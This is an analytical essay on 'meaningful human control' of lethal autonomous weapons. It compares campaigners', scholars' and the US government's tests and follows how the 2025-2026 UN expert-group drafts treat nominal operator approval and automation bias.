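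In its 2016 memorandum, Human Rights Watch asked for human control over the selection and engagement of targets in individual attacks. It wanted people to make these choices because they can apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation, and because empathy can hold them back from killing. A person who authorises whatever the machine selects contributes neither judgment nor empathy. But the memorandum set no minimum for how much she must know or how long she must have to decide, so it relies on the word "meaningful" to exclude her.

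Human Rights Watch was more precise about the power an operator needs. It borrowed from the law on commanders, under which a superior is liable for subordinates' crimes only if he had the material ability to prevent or punish them. An operator has no such ability if the targets she rejects keep coming back until she accepts them. In 2007 the International Court of Justice, deciding when a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group, required effective control over each operation, not just over the group's actions in general. Human Rights Watch took this as a model for control over each attack.

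Its comparison with landmines is weaker. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off but permits those that a soldier detonates by remote control. One government explained that such a soldier "assesses the situation and makes a deliberate decision". The treaty contains no test of whether he does. A soldier with orders to detonate the mine whenever a sensor beeps would apparently be using a lawful weapon, though his decision is as nominal as the one made at the fire button.

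### Three components drawn from existing practice

Horowitz and Scharre started from weapons that armed forces already used without much controversy. They considered soldiers storming a building, pilots firing at aircraft or bombing targets on the ground, ships launching missiles beyond the horizon, and guns that shoot down incoming rockets. They then looked for what these cases had in common and proposed three components of meaningful human control:

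1. People make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have the training to control it.

They intended these components to ensure that someone is legally accountable for a strike, that someone bears moral responsibility for it, and that the weapon does not run out of control if it fails. The person at the fire button has made no informed decision. An operator who has never learned what the software's red outline means lacks the required training. B.'s approvals would fail the information requirement, because knowing that a target is a man is almost no help in judging whether killing him is lawful.

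Captain Lewis's approvals might meet Horowitz and Scharre's test for some targets and not for others. Eight seconds may be enough to assess a rocket launcher alone in a field, but not a house with the curtains drawn. Horowitz and Scharre set no minimum time and do not list the power to refuse as a separate component. An operator who knows the target is wrong and approves it under orders has made an informed, conscious decision. Their components would help a court hold her accountable, but would not prevent the strike.

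They write that in all their examples "no one is merely pushing a button when they see a light blink on". They present this as a description of current practice, but support it with accounts of how engagements usually work, not observations of operators. If some missile crews did approve whatever appeared on their screens, their method of drawing a standard from existing practice could make that acceptable.

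### The quarrel over past weapons

Horowitz and Scharre mainly object that hardly any weapon has ever met ICRAC's standards. Soldiers have attacked without full awareness of the target area "since at least the invention of the catapult", and someone who throws a rock cannot call it back. They argue that a definition excluding even slings and thrown rocks is of little use for understanding what autonomy changes, and that armed forces would resist it. By their count, at least 30 countries had defensive systems that fire without a person pressing a button for each target, and these had been in service for decades without serious doubts about their legality.

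ICRAC had already partly answered the point about defensive systems. In its closing statement to the May meeting, ICRAC (2014) allowed that a general ban might leave room for certain purely defensive automated systems. Two months earlier, Sharkey had explained that guns such as Phalanx might be acceptable because they stay on a fixed base, repeat a small set of actions against munitions, and work under constant human monitoring where civilians are at little risk. Allowing these systems exempts them from the standards, since nobody deliberates about each incoming shell. The exemption is sensible because deliberation would seldom change the decision, but it does not cover a pilot who fires at a distant aircraft using sensor data alone.

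The objection about the thrown rock depends on reading "abort the attack" as "recall the projectile". ICRAC's wording also allows a looser reading, in which an attack may consist of many shots, so a catapult crew that sees children on the wall can abort it after the first stone. On this reading, old weapons can often satisfy the condition, and so can a modern artillery battery with an observer, but a single missile that cannot change course still fails it.

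A defender of ICRAC could also say that the rock and the catapult may miss, but they do not pick a different target. Their user has chosen what to aim at, however little she knows about it, whereas a weapon that searches for matching vehicles may hit something its user has never considered. That is the new feature Horowitz and Scharre were asking for. ICRAC's demand for full awareness does not single out this feature, because a bomber crew attacking a known bunker through cloud would also fail to meet it.

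The law requires feasible precautions, and modern sensors, such as those on drones, make more precautions feasible than a catapult crew had. What commanders once had to accept is therefore also a poor measure of what they should accept now. Horowitz and Scharre could agree, because they ask for information adequate to the case, but their argument from history does not show how much information is adequate. The ICRC (2016) made a more modest claim for the same evidence, that experience with existing weapons could inform the debate.

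Fast decisions are a problem for both sides. A soldier storming a room has no time for the deliberation that ICRAC demands. Horowitz and Scharre can point to the commander who planned the raid and set the rules for opening fire. Sharkey would answer that practice makes fast reasoning good for routine tasks but not reliable for judging whether a target is legitimate. He also warned against concluding that a machine should take over when people perform badly. The job may not suit human psychology, he wrote, and a designer can change the job.

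Horowitz and Scharre are right that "full" awareness is too much to ask, because nobody has it and a commander can notice a school bus without knowing everything else about a valley. Their own standard of "sufficient information" is easier to meet, but it is also easier to abuse, because the armed force that wants the strike will usually decide whether its officers had enough.

### A sliding scale with a strict default

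The Italian lawyer Daniele Amoroso and philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini concluded that no single level of control suits every weapon. ICRAC issued an early version of their proposal (Amoroso and Tamburrini 2019), so the campaigners were not committed to one uniform standard. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini 2021) gives the fullest account.

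One proposal begins with three roles that a human operator must always fill. As a "fail-safe actor", the operator prevents a malfunctioning weapon from striking civilians. As an "accountability attractor", the operator is someone a court can hold criminally responsible. As a "moral agency enactor", the operator ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives.

The argument for a human fail-safe is that even a machine that errs less often than soldiers on average may make errors a soldier would easily catch. Researchers have tricked image-recognition systems into taking a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle, mistakes that hardly any person would make. Such errors are a reason to keep a human check on even a very reliable machine, provided that the person looks at the object itself and not just at the machine's label for it.

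To decide how much control a given use requires, Amoroso and Tamburrini propose rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this level of control". The conditions concern what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. The levels are Sharkey's, slightly modified. Levels 1 and 2 apply by default, and states can agree on exceptions:

- Level 4, supervision with a veto, may be enough for defensive systems that fire only at objects such as incoming shells.
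- Level 3 may be enough for a planned strike, because people have already chosen the target and the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed.
- Level 3 may also be enough against people in places without civilians, such as some deserts, where the operator checks whether anyone is surrendering or wounded.

A weapon that loiters, learns or operates in a swarm is harder to predict, which moves it back towards the default. Level 5 is unacceptable unless the limits on space and time are so tight that the commander really makes the targeting decisions. A salvo at one identified line of tanks is acceptable, and even counts as level 1, because a person has picked out the whole line. A Brimstone missile searching an area marked on a map is a borderline case that they would not exempt.

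Amoroso and Tamburrini's most useful addition is the default, under which a new weapon that nobody foresaw would need level 1 or 2 control until states agreed otherwise. States would have to notify one another of any exception they wanted and justify it. Governments that dislike the default could refuse the whole treaty, and Amoroso and Tamburrini expected resistance from major military powers. The ICRC's 2021 proposal, by contrast, would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and would allow others within limits.

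Their scheme handles nominal approval less well. Its exception for deserts relies on a level 3 operator to notice a raised hand or a wounded man, the kind of contradictory evidence Sharkey expects her to miss. The accountability role is also a problem, because Captain Lewis fills it simply by having her name in the log, and she can then shield the colonel who set her pace. Amoroso and Tamburrini would reply that she must fill all three roles, and that a court must be able to hold her justly responsible. They also want operators trained on the software's likely failures, and they want the software to explain its suggestions. An explanation such as "selected for engine heat" would at least give an operator a reason to check for tractors.

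### The tests side by side

The table compares what each test requires. Heyns's entries come mainly from the objections to nominal supervision in his 2013 report.

| Test | Information | Time | Understanding of the weapon | Power to refuse | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and ICRAC | Full awareness of the target area | Enough to deliberate on the target and likely harm | No separate condition | A means to suspend or abort rapidly | No separate condition |
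| Heyns | Practical access to what lies behind the machine's decision | A moment of deliberation where feasible | Enough for a commander to be liable | An override that works in practice | A human takes responsibility for the decision to kill |
| Human Rights Watch | Enough for human judgement to inform the decision | No minimum | Knowledge of the decision-making process | Ability to prevent an unlawful attack | Criminal liability, even for using a weapon without control |
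| Horowitz and Scharre | Enough to ensure the strike is lawful | No minimum; sometimes seconds | A tested weapon and trained operators | No duty to be able to recall a weapon | An identifiable person who decides |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Clear information about how the machine processes data | No minimum | Explanations of its choices, and training on its limits | Choice, approval or veto, depending on the level | A person whom a court can justly convict |

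An inspector could check most of these conditions from outside. Screens show what information operators receive, rosters and logs show how long they have to decide, and training records show what they have learned about the weapon. The power to refuse is harder to check, because the inspector has to find out what happened to officers who refused.

An inspector could not tell from these records whether an officer who has everything the table lists still accepts each proposal out of habit. Habitual acceptance would not meet ICRAC's standard of "active cognitive participation" or Horowitz and Scharre's standard of "conscious decisions". To detect it, the inspector would have to include some wrong targets in an exercise and see whether the officer stopped them.

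## Meaningful, sufficient or appropriate: the choice of adjective

Diplomats have mostly argued about these tests by debating which adjective should come before "human control" or "human judgement" in a policy or draft treaty. Article 36 chose "meaningful" in 2013 and explained why in Moyes's paper of April 2016. According to the paper, the word is broad and general, whereas "appropriate" depends on the context. It derives from a principle, while "effective" and "sufficient" refer to an outcome, and it implies human meaning rather than something "administrative, technical or bureaucratic".

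The last reason is closest to the complaint about nominal approval. A person who presses the fire button whenever the light comes on is performing an administrative act. Her name is recorded in the log, but she exercises no judgement about the attack.

Article 36 conceded that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" could replace "meaningful", and that all five words would stay vague until states agreed on the elements of control. It thought critics who focused on the adjective were missing the point, and suspected that some diplomats were uneasy about a phrase that no state had proposed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that people still use several of these phrases interchangeably. But the words are not quite equivalent, because each gives a government a different way to justify relying on the person at the fire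 button.

### Six adjectives and one operator

"Meaningful" is the adjective campaigners use. In September 2025, 42 states also used it in a joint statement to the GGE, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional education. Article 36 uses the word to exclude an operator who only presses the fire button, so a government that accepts it in that sense can hardly defend her role as meaningful control. A government that ignores the word's origin could argue that her role is meaningful because nothing fires until she presses the button.

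"Sufficient" becomes a useful word once a treaty says what the control has to be sufficient for. Horowitz and Scharre use the word in their test, and so does Article 36. If the purpose is to keep unlawful strikes rare, and the light is right 99 times in 100, the government can argue that pressing the button is sufficient. Pressing it is clearly not sufficient if the purpose is to have somebody weigh each attack.

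"Effective" already has a meaning in the law on commanders and on states that back armed groups, where it concerns the power to direct or prevent what others do. The operator at the fire button has that power, because the weapon would not fire if she took her hand away. The word therefore excludes an approver who lacks power more clearly than one who doesn't know what she is approving.

Article 36's own definition of lethal autonomous weapons uses the word "necessary", which depends on requirements set by some other rule. If a treaty listed knowledge of the target as a requirement, the operator would fail immediately. Without such a list, a government that cares only about results could say that a good enough light makes further control unnecessary.

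The United States, NATO and Britain all use "appropriate". NATO's principles on military AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and a British defence publication of November 2024 calls for "appropriate human oversight", as The Cove reports. Hardly anyone wants an officer to deliberate about each missile approaching a ship, so a low level of judgement can be appropriate there. But the word sets no minimum, and a government could call the same low level appropriate for attacking 300 targets a night in a city.

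"Context-appropriate" makes the dependence on circumstances explicit, which gives critics a small advantage because they can ask which circumstance justifies the arrangement. If the operator presses a button when a light comes on aboard a warship in an empty sea, her government can point to the speed of the incoming missile and the absence of civilians. If she does the same above a town, the government has to name something about the town that makes the light a sufficient basis for her approval. Her control may still count as appropriate if the government alone judges its answer.

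### Control, judgement and involvement

The noun after the adjective matters at least as much. Control is the power to determine what the weapon does. Judgement means forming a view about whether this attack should go ahead, and involvement means having some part in the process. People can have one of these without the others:

| Person | Involvement | Judgement | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the button whenever the light comes on | Yes | None | Can withhold fire, but has no information that would give her a reason to |
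| Sees that the target is a school bus, but the software returns it until she accepts | Yes | Yes | None in practice |
| Has a working stop button but is watching another screen | Slight | None | Yes, but unused |
| Studies a valley, then activates a weapon that searches it for ten minutes | Yes | Yes, about the area | Yes, until activation |

A rule that required only human involvement would permit all four, and a rule that required only control might permit the operator at the fire button. "Judgement" is the noun for what she lacks.

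Article 36 dealt with this by making judgement an element of control and treating control as the means by which a person acts on a legal judgement. Scholars quoted in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) link the two more tightly, requiring the behaviour of the whole system, operators included, to "covary with moral reasons" of a human being. If the appearance of a school bus is a reason to hold fire, the system has to hold fire for that reason. The operator with the light fails this requirement because the bus makes no difference to what she does. The operator who recognises the bus but cannot reject it as a target also fails, although her judgement is sound.

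### What the American directive requires

The American government uses the term "judgment" instead of "control" in its policy, which the Department of Defense set out in *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) and revised on 25 January 2023. Both versions require autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The revision changed "shall be designed" to "will be designed" but otherwise kept the wording of this requirement.

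The sentence concerns design, so a weapon complies if it allows its users to exercise judgement, whether or not they do. If Captain Lewis's screen showed her everything she needed, the weapon would meet the requirement even though her colonel gives her eight seconds for each target.

Other clauses of the directive do more to exclude the fire button. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) points out that the interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", so that they can make informed decisions about engaging targets. A single light would presumably fail that test. The directive also requires realistic testing and training in the weapon's limitations. Senior officials must approve the weapons the directive covers before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need (Congressional Research Service,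 2026).

The Department of Defense directive exempts systems that are not weapons, so software that proposes targets for a person to approve falls outside it unless the software is part of a weapon. DiNapoli gives three examples from an American army demonstration in 2020. One system combined data from many sensors, a second recognised threats and produced coordinates, and a third matched each target with a weapon. None of the three was a weapon system. An officer could approve whatever such a chain of systems proposed, and the directive would not govern how the systems chose it.

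### The objection to "control"

An American paper of August 2018, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no fixed level of human judgement suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. On this account, human judgement requires people to take part in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually.

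In May 2024 the United States repeated the argument to the UN Secretary-General, writing that "a focus on ‘control’ would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges". It held that the real issue is whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Designers, testers and trainers can all contribute to that, and a computer may perform some functions better than a person. A missile that steers itself for the last kilometre may be more likely to hit the intended tank than one an operator steers. Measuring human control by the amount of steering would then favour the less accurate missile.

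This is a good argument against treating control as manual operation. The example of the operator at the fire button supports it, because she operates the weapon by hand without thinking about the target. The weakness is in the standard the United States puts in place of control, because an intention may be as broad as "destroy the tanks in this province", and a machine can carry it out faithfully without anyone having judged any particular attack.

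Article 36 also accepted that context matters, because it affects how much a person must find out to make an informed judgement. Under the American formula, context instead determines how much judgement anyone must exercise, which may be very little.

Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the directive's recognition that human judgement has value, but objected that neither version specifies what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides. If the armed force that wants the weapon also sets the level, it can keep lowering that level as the software improves or the war gets worse, without formally abandoning the policy. The senior review offers some protection, but the reviewers belong to the same department and apply the same undefined word.

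### An army lawyer's case for "meaningful"

DiNapoli, a major in the US Army's legal corps, argues that his department should adopt meaningful human control throughout targeting, including for the software that proposes targets. He also wants officials to stop using the term "in the loop". A person can be in the loop whether "awake or asleep at the switch", he writes, because the term sets no standard for the quality of that person's involvement.

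DiNapoli answers the American objection by arguing that his government has read "control" too narrowly. Its 2018 paper refers repeatedly to "manual control", but the word's ordinary meaning also covers restraint and direction. He asks how a state could ensure that machines carry out a commander's intention except by controlling them. He thinks the department's testing, training and supervision already amount to meaningful human control under another name. He also thinks that by adopting the phrase, the United States could influence what other countries mean by it.

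He proposes that human control is generally meaningful if "a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise it as designers and testers, operators, or supervisors. Less control in one role requires more in another. He compares this to a father who lets his own well-taught child walk ahead in the park but takes hold of a neighbour's child near the road.

Understanding is the hardest requirement to meet. In one of his examples, an analyst sends an AI platform a carefully worded request for ten priority targets. He concludes that her control is an illusion if the platform's developers do not understand how it produces the list. The analyst need not understand the code herself, just as a soldier can fire a mortar without studying Newtonian mechanics, but someone must have understood the weapon before the soldier received it.

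DiNapoli counts the part played by the operator at the fire button as meaningful only if she has real understanding and the ability to decide. A "reflexive red-button-pusher" contributes nothing, so designers or supervisors have to supply all the meaningful control. On his account, a government could not cite the operator's name in the log as evidence of control.

But his standard is much weaker than Article 36's in another respect. He accepts that a gun which shoots down rockets by itself may be under meaningful human control because engineers programmed and tested it well, and that a supervisor may control a swarm of drones without overseeing each targeting decision. Article 36 demanded control over individual attacks, and Roff and Moyes refused to accept good testing as a substitute for a commander's judgement. DiNapoli also drops the requirement that a human be able to intervene, which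 he finds in most other definitions and considers at odds with what armed forces already do. These changes make the phrase easier for Washington to accept, but campaigners would get the word "meaningful" without much of what they wanted it to require. His scheme also doesn't specify how much testing would make up for the absence of an officer who looks at the target.

DiNapoli wants to keep people involved because he thinks humans on one side of a war should recognise the humanity of those on the other. He imagines an autonomous Reaper drone following enemy fighters through a city. It fires when they turn into a quieter street and kills several civilians, though no civilians would have been nearby one block further on. He thinks the strike may have been lawful but that a person might have waited. The example is less clear than he suggests, since a commander who could wait one block without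 losing any military advantage may well have a legal duty to do so. It still shows the kind of judgement at issue, because an operator who presses the button when the light comes on would have fired in the same street as the drone.

### The directive in 2026

In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) warned that a January Pentagon memorandum on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement of appropriate human judgement. Later evidence suggests that the requirement survived. Liang (2026) still described it as established policy that summer in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In June, a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

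The official described a stronger commitment than the text contains. DiNapoli reports that the department's policy does not mention the loop, and the directive also covers autonomous weapons, which by definition have no operator in the loop.

The directive's wording may not last. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum requiring the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review the policy every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would reduce the risks of any revision that limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the last confirmed wording dates from January 2023.

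Congress might write the formula into law. Liang reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill under which the department would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive requires weapons that allow judgement, but the bill would go further and require people to use it. Captain Lewis's colonel could then be in breach even if her screen was excellent. The draft would also require a means of stopping the weapon and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. NOTUS observed that it still does not describe adequate judgement, and Liang thought its passage through Congress uncertain. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon.

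### A phrase with something for each side

The GGE decides by consensus, so a draft that used only the American vocabulary or only the campaigners' had little chance of adoption. The chair's rolling text uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Judgement" comes from the American directive, and "control" is the word Article 36 and the 42 states wanted. "Context-appropriate" condenses the American argument that no single level suits every case. Britain had already combined the two vocabularies. Its policy, as quoted in The Cove, promises meaningful human control, the campaigners' phrase, "through context-appropriate human involvement".

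Each side also gave something up. The draft includes "control", a word the United States had told the Secretary-General would obscure the issue. Campaigners lost "meaningful", the adjective Article 36 had used in its argument about the fire button, but they got both "judgement" and "control". Read strictly, this is better for them than "control" alone, because an operator meets only half of the requirement if he can withhold fire but has no basis for judging the target, or if he recognises the school bus but cannot refuse to fire on it.

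The adjective applies to both nouns, however, so a government can argue that the context calls for little of either. How far it can take this argument depends on the measures the drafts attach to the phrase. In their 2024 submissions to the Secretary-General, states had tried to list what human control consists of. The Lieber Institute's summary includes enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, limits on targets, area and duration, the ability to interrupt the system, and the ability to exercise judgement "to the extent required by international humanitarian law". A state that believes the law requires a person to judge every attack can accept those words, and so can a state that believes a well-tested light is enough.

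## Whether a button press takes a weapon outside the draft international rules

The draft rules on judgement and control apply only to weapons that count as "lethal autonomous weapon systems". Suppose an army owns a gun that finds, chooses and shoots targets by itself, and an engineer modifies it to wait for an operator to press a button. The operator presses it whenever a light comes on. She adds no judgement, but the army could argue that the gun is no longer autonomous and that nothing in the draft applies to it.

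Whether this argument works depends on a few words that the GGE rewrote several times. A provisional version of November 2024, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2025), described a system that can "identify and/or select" a target and engage it. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), dated 18 December, described one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator ...". The GGE adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25, which Aurel Sari quotes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

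The 2024 wording covered a weapon that selected and engaged targets on its own, even if a person had identified them. The later wording dropped "and/or", which narrowed the description. Under it, a person who intervenes in identifying, selecting or engaging targets may take the weapon outside the rules.

### Two readings of "intervention"

The engineer's button exempts the gun from the draft rules if "intervention" means any human act that the weapon must wait for. This is the more natural reading, since a human operates the system and the gun cannot engage anything without her. It also matches the usual distinction between an autonomous weapon and one with a human in the loop. An inspector could apply it by checking whether the gun fires when nobody presses the button.

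The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gave this reading some support on 31 August 2026. He told delegates that "this characterization is not about human control" and that they would deal with other issues in later paragraphs, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the session. But those later paragraphs apply only to weapons that meet the characterization. If a nominal approval takes a weapon outside it, the paragraph under which the quality of that approval would be judged doesn't apply.

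On the other reading, a person intervenes only if she contributes something to identifying, selecting or engaging the target. The operator with the light contributes nothing to the first two tasks and only a mechanical step to the third, so the gun is still autonomous. This reading fits the purpose of the rules much better. Cameroon's delegate came close to this view when he said that human design and programming are not enough to establish meaningful control at the moment of force, though he did not mention nominal approval.

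The weakness of classifying a weapon by how its operator reviews targets is that its legal category could depend on who is on duty. The gun might count as autonomous when Captain Lewis is on shift and has eight seconds for each target, but not when a colleague takes twenty minutes. Governments would find it hard to review or trade weapons under such a rule.

### What "capable" adds

The word "capable" removes part of this difficulty. In August, India wanted the description to cover only systems "designed to" perform the three tasks, and China wanted it limited to systems designed primarily to kill people. In den Bosch refused, pointing out that an 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun had proved extremely effective against tanks. When one draft left out the word "can", Russia, Britain and Ireland asked him to restore it. Ireland's delegate said that without it, the text might seem to refer to a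 system's design and intent.

Before the adoption, in den Bosch put the group's understanding on record. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, he explained that "is capable of" governs everything that follows it, and that a system's purpose and primary function do not matter. A gun with an automatic mode is therefore covered even if a person approves every shot. The guard robots on the Korean border, which had such a mode although humans operated them, would be covered too. A government cannot exempt such a weapon by promising never to use the automatic mode.

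The engineer's gun is harder to classify because it no longer has an automatic mode. ICRAC (2018) warned that if a weapon can find, track and prioritise targets and needs only a "go" signal, making it fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch. It saw a significant risk that states would secretly prepare this option for weapons officially under human control. The chair's statement does not settle whether "capable" includes what a weapon could do after a quick software update. If it does, the gun is covered, but if the word refers only to the software installed today, the gun is exempt, at least on the reading that every press counts.

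The word "capable" also lets a reviewer apply the stricter reading without determining whether Captain Lewis judged a target. The reviewer could ask whether the weapon would work just as well with an operator who judged nothing. The answer depends on the weapon, so it stays the same from shift to shift. But this test would cover most weapons that propose their own targets, however carefully people use them, and many governments would resist it. Czechia was already worried that the description might automatically include missile defences, and wanted it to take account of what people and machines each do in a particular operation.

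### Targets that a person has determined

Paragraph 25 contains a second possible exemption, which applies when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. A missile fired at one tank that the crew has chosen is therefore exempt. Setting target characteristics in advance is not enough, so the rules still cover a missile that searches an area for anything shaped like a tank.

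An officer who accepts a vehicle that software proposes as a target could claim to have determined a specific target, even if she never looked at it. In den Bosch said on 4 September that a "specific group" means one that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation, and not a category from which the system chooses. The word "themselves" suggests that accepting a machine's choice is not enough. But he was distinguishing groups from categories, and a government could reply that he said nothing about approvals.

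Ireland called this exemption a loophole for another reason. Like Article 36, it worried that an operator's assessment of a target loses value the longer the weapon operates. In den Bosch suggested that personnel should also have to determine "the moment of engagement". Britain preferred "circumstances", objecting that nobody determines the exact moment for mines or loitering munitions. Singapore wanted to leave the addition out. The understanding that in den Bosch later read into the record does not mention time.

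### Software that only proposes targets

Decision-support systems are mostly outside the draft. Australia's delegate said in August that the text was not meant to cover software that provides information to an autonomous weapon, but the final wording may still cover some of it. Earlier drafts covered components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. According to Sari, this excluded equipment the weapon could work without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The adopted report covers components "operating together". In den Bosch considered this a simpler way to say the same thing, but Sari disagrees. He argues that in a network where different sensors and programs may supply the target each time, a component might be covered merely because it is capable of contributing.

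Even on Sari's broad reading, the draft probably does not cover Lavender. The program rated people, but officers, commanders and pilots still had to act on a name before a strike took place, so the program and the aircraft could not together have engaged anyone without them. The case would be different if software sent coordinates straight to an armed drone, which attacked once an officer tapped "accept". The software and the drone would be operating together, and only the tap would separate them from an autonomous weapon. Whether the draft covers them would again depend on whether the tap is an intervention.

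An army could stay clearly outside the draft rules by keeping the software separate from the weapon and having a clerk copy the coordinates from one screen to another. France's delegate observed that systems outside the draft's description remain subject to IHL, so there is no legal void. The army would still have to verify targets, but it would not have to follow the draft's measures on training, interfaces or automation bias. Governments may discuss this software elsewhere, since UN discussions have created a new forum on military uses of AI (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026, *AI in the Military Domain*).

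### The measures of December 2025

The December text is a useful guide to what the rules might require of a covered weapon. It says that complying with international law requires judgement and control, and lists measures that states "should" take. The table applies the main measures to the operator who has only a light and to Captain Lewis, assuming that her screen shows everything relevant but she still has eight seconds for each target.

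| Measure | Rules out the operator with the light? | Rules out Captain Lewis? |
|---|---|---|
| A human assesses the legal obligations | Only if nobody else assesses the attack | Only if nobody else assesses the attack |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | No | No |
| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | No | No |
| Training in what the system can and cannot do | Only if she lacks it | Only if she lacks it |
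| Understandable interfaces | Doubtful | No |
| Steps against automation bias | Depends on the steps | Depends on the steps |

Human assessment, seemingly the strongest measure in the draft, calls for a person to assess legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. The draft does not specify who should do this or whether they must do it for every attack. A lawyer who studied the weapon's likely effects on Monday might satisfy the measure for a thousand button presses later in the week. If the army relies on Captain Lewis alone, eight seconds is very unlikely to be enough time for the assessment.

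The limits reduce the harm a nominal approver can do, but they don't require her to judge anything. The limit on the number of engagements may not even reduce the harm, because it counts only those that a weapon can undertake "autonomously". If each button press is an intervention, none of the 300 strikes that Captain Lewis's colonel wants each night is autonomous. A rule against a system significantly changing its own mission parameters "without human intervention" has the same problem, because software could propose attacking pickups as well as tanks and an officer could click "accept".

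The deactivation measure would help an operator who notices a mistake, but it does not require anyone to watch for one. The draft lets a state choose self-destruction instead, so a timer would be enough to comply.

Stop Killer Robots (2026), formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told the GGE in March that users' functional understanding of a system is a key component of meaningful human control, and welcomed the measures on training and interfaces for that reason. Training could teach the operator what makes the light come on, but she still could not see whether this target was a tractor. The interface requirement is weaker than it looks, because a light is easy to understand but gives her almost no information, and the December text does not list what an interface has to show.

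Only the measure on automation bias directly addresses people who accept a machine's output too readily. States should take steps to prevent and mitigate this bias "as much as possible". That wording might allow an army to comply just by putting up a poster, or by slipping wrong targets into its exercises and retraining officers who approve them.

This measure is also a reason not to exempt weapons that wait for a button press. It would have some use even if they were exempt, because commanders and supervisors can trust an autonomous weapon too much. But it matters most for people who approve proposed targets one by one, and if every approval counts as an intervention, the rules exclude many of the weapons those people use.

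### What the September report kept and dropped

The final text went through at least three more drafts, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, dates to 5 June, 7 July and 3 September. The requirement of judgement and control survived, but the word order apparently changed. At a preparatory meeting the week after the adoption, the United States and Brazil both spoke of "control and human judgment", according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In that order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control", so a government could argue that software may supply the control as long as a person supplies the judgement. This is bad for anyone who wants a human to be able to stop the weapon, but human judgement is still required.

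Italy's delegate added that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". This wording reasonably covers a commander who studies a valley before activating a weapon. But a government whose operator only presses a button could also say that its programmers had exercised judgement indirectly, years before the attack.

The report also kept measures on reducing risk, together with a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects, and provisions on responsibility. Several measures that could have exposed nominal approval disappeared or became weaker:

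- Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the removal of design and development, ethical considerations, and all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.
- France counted limits on a system's ability to change its mission parameters among the elements that still needed work, along with the technical details of testing and the practical side of accountability.
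- Brazil regretted that the report did not recognise the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The December text had included one.
- Mexico wanted a clearer definition of human judgement and control and firmer provisions on preventing bias, without distinguishing automation bias from bias in data.
- Panama missed some of the practical guidance on how to apply judgement and control.

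The draft rules had already lost their explainability and traceability requirements once. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) criticized the December draft for no longer requiring a weapon's effects to be explainable to the people responsible for using it. By July a similar requirement was back, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which urged states to keep it. Both qualities matter for nominal approval because an explanation can prompt an operator to look again, and a traceable record could help investigators find out what she saw before pressing the button.

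The ICRC also wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, neither of which was in the July draft. These rules would do much more to prevent strikes on civilians than a vague duty of judgement, because they do not depend on anyone being alert. But the proposed ban covers only weapons that meet the general description of an autonomous weapon, so a government that wanted a machine to target people could add an approval button and claim that the ban did not apply.

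### What governments think they agreed to

Turkey gave the plainest account of how little the text might change. Its delegate said on 4 September that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant, direct human control over every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, also understood each "must" in the text as reflecting a state's existing obligations.

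If Turkey is right, a state that relies on nominal approval breaks the law only if existing law already forbids this, which depends on the disputed question of whether IHL requires a person to judge each attack. Turkey's declaration does not bind other states, but its position is hard to disprove because the report's elements were adopted by consensus without a decision on their legal nature.

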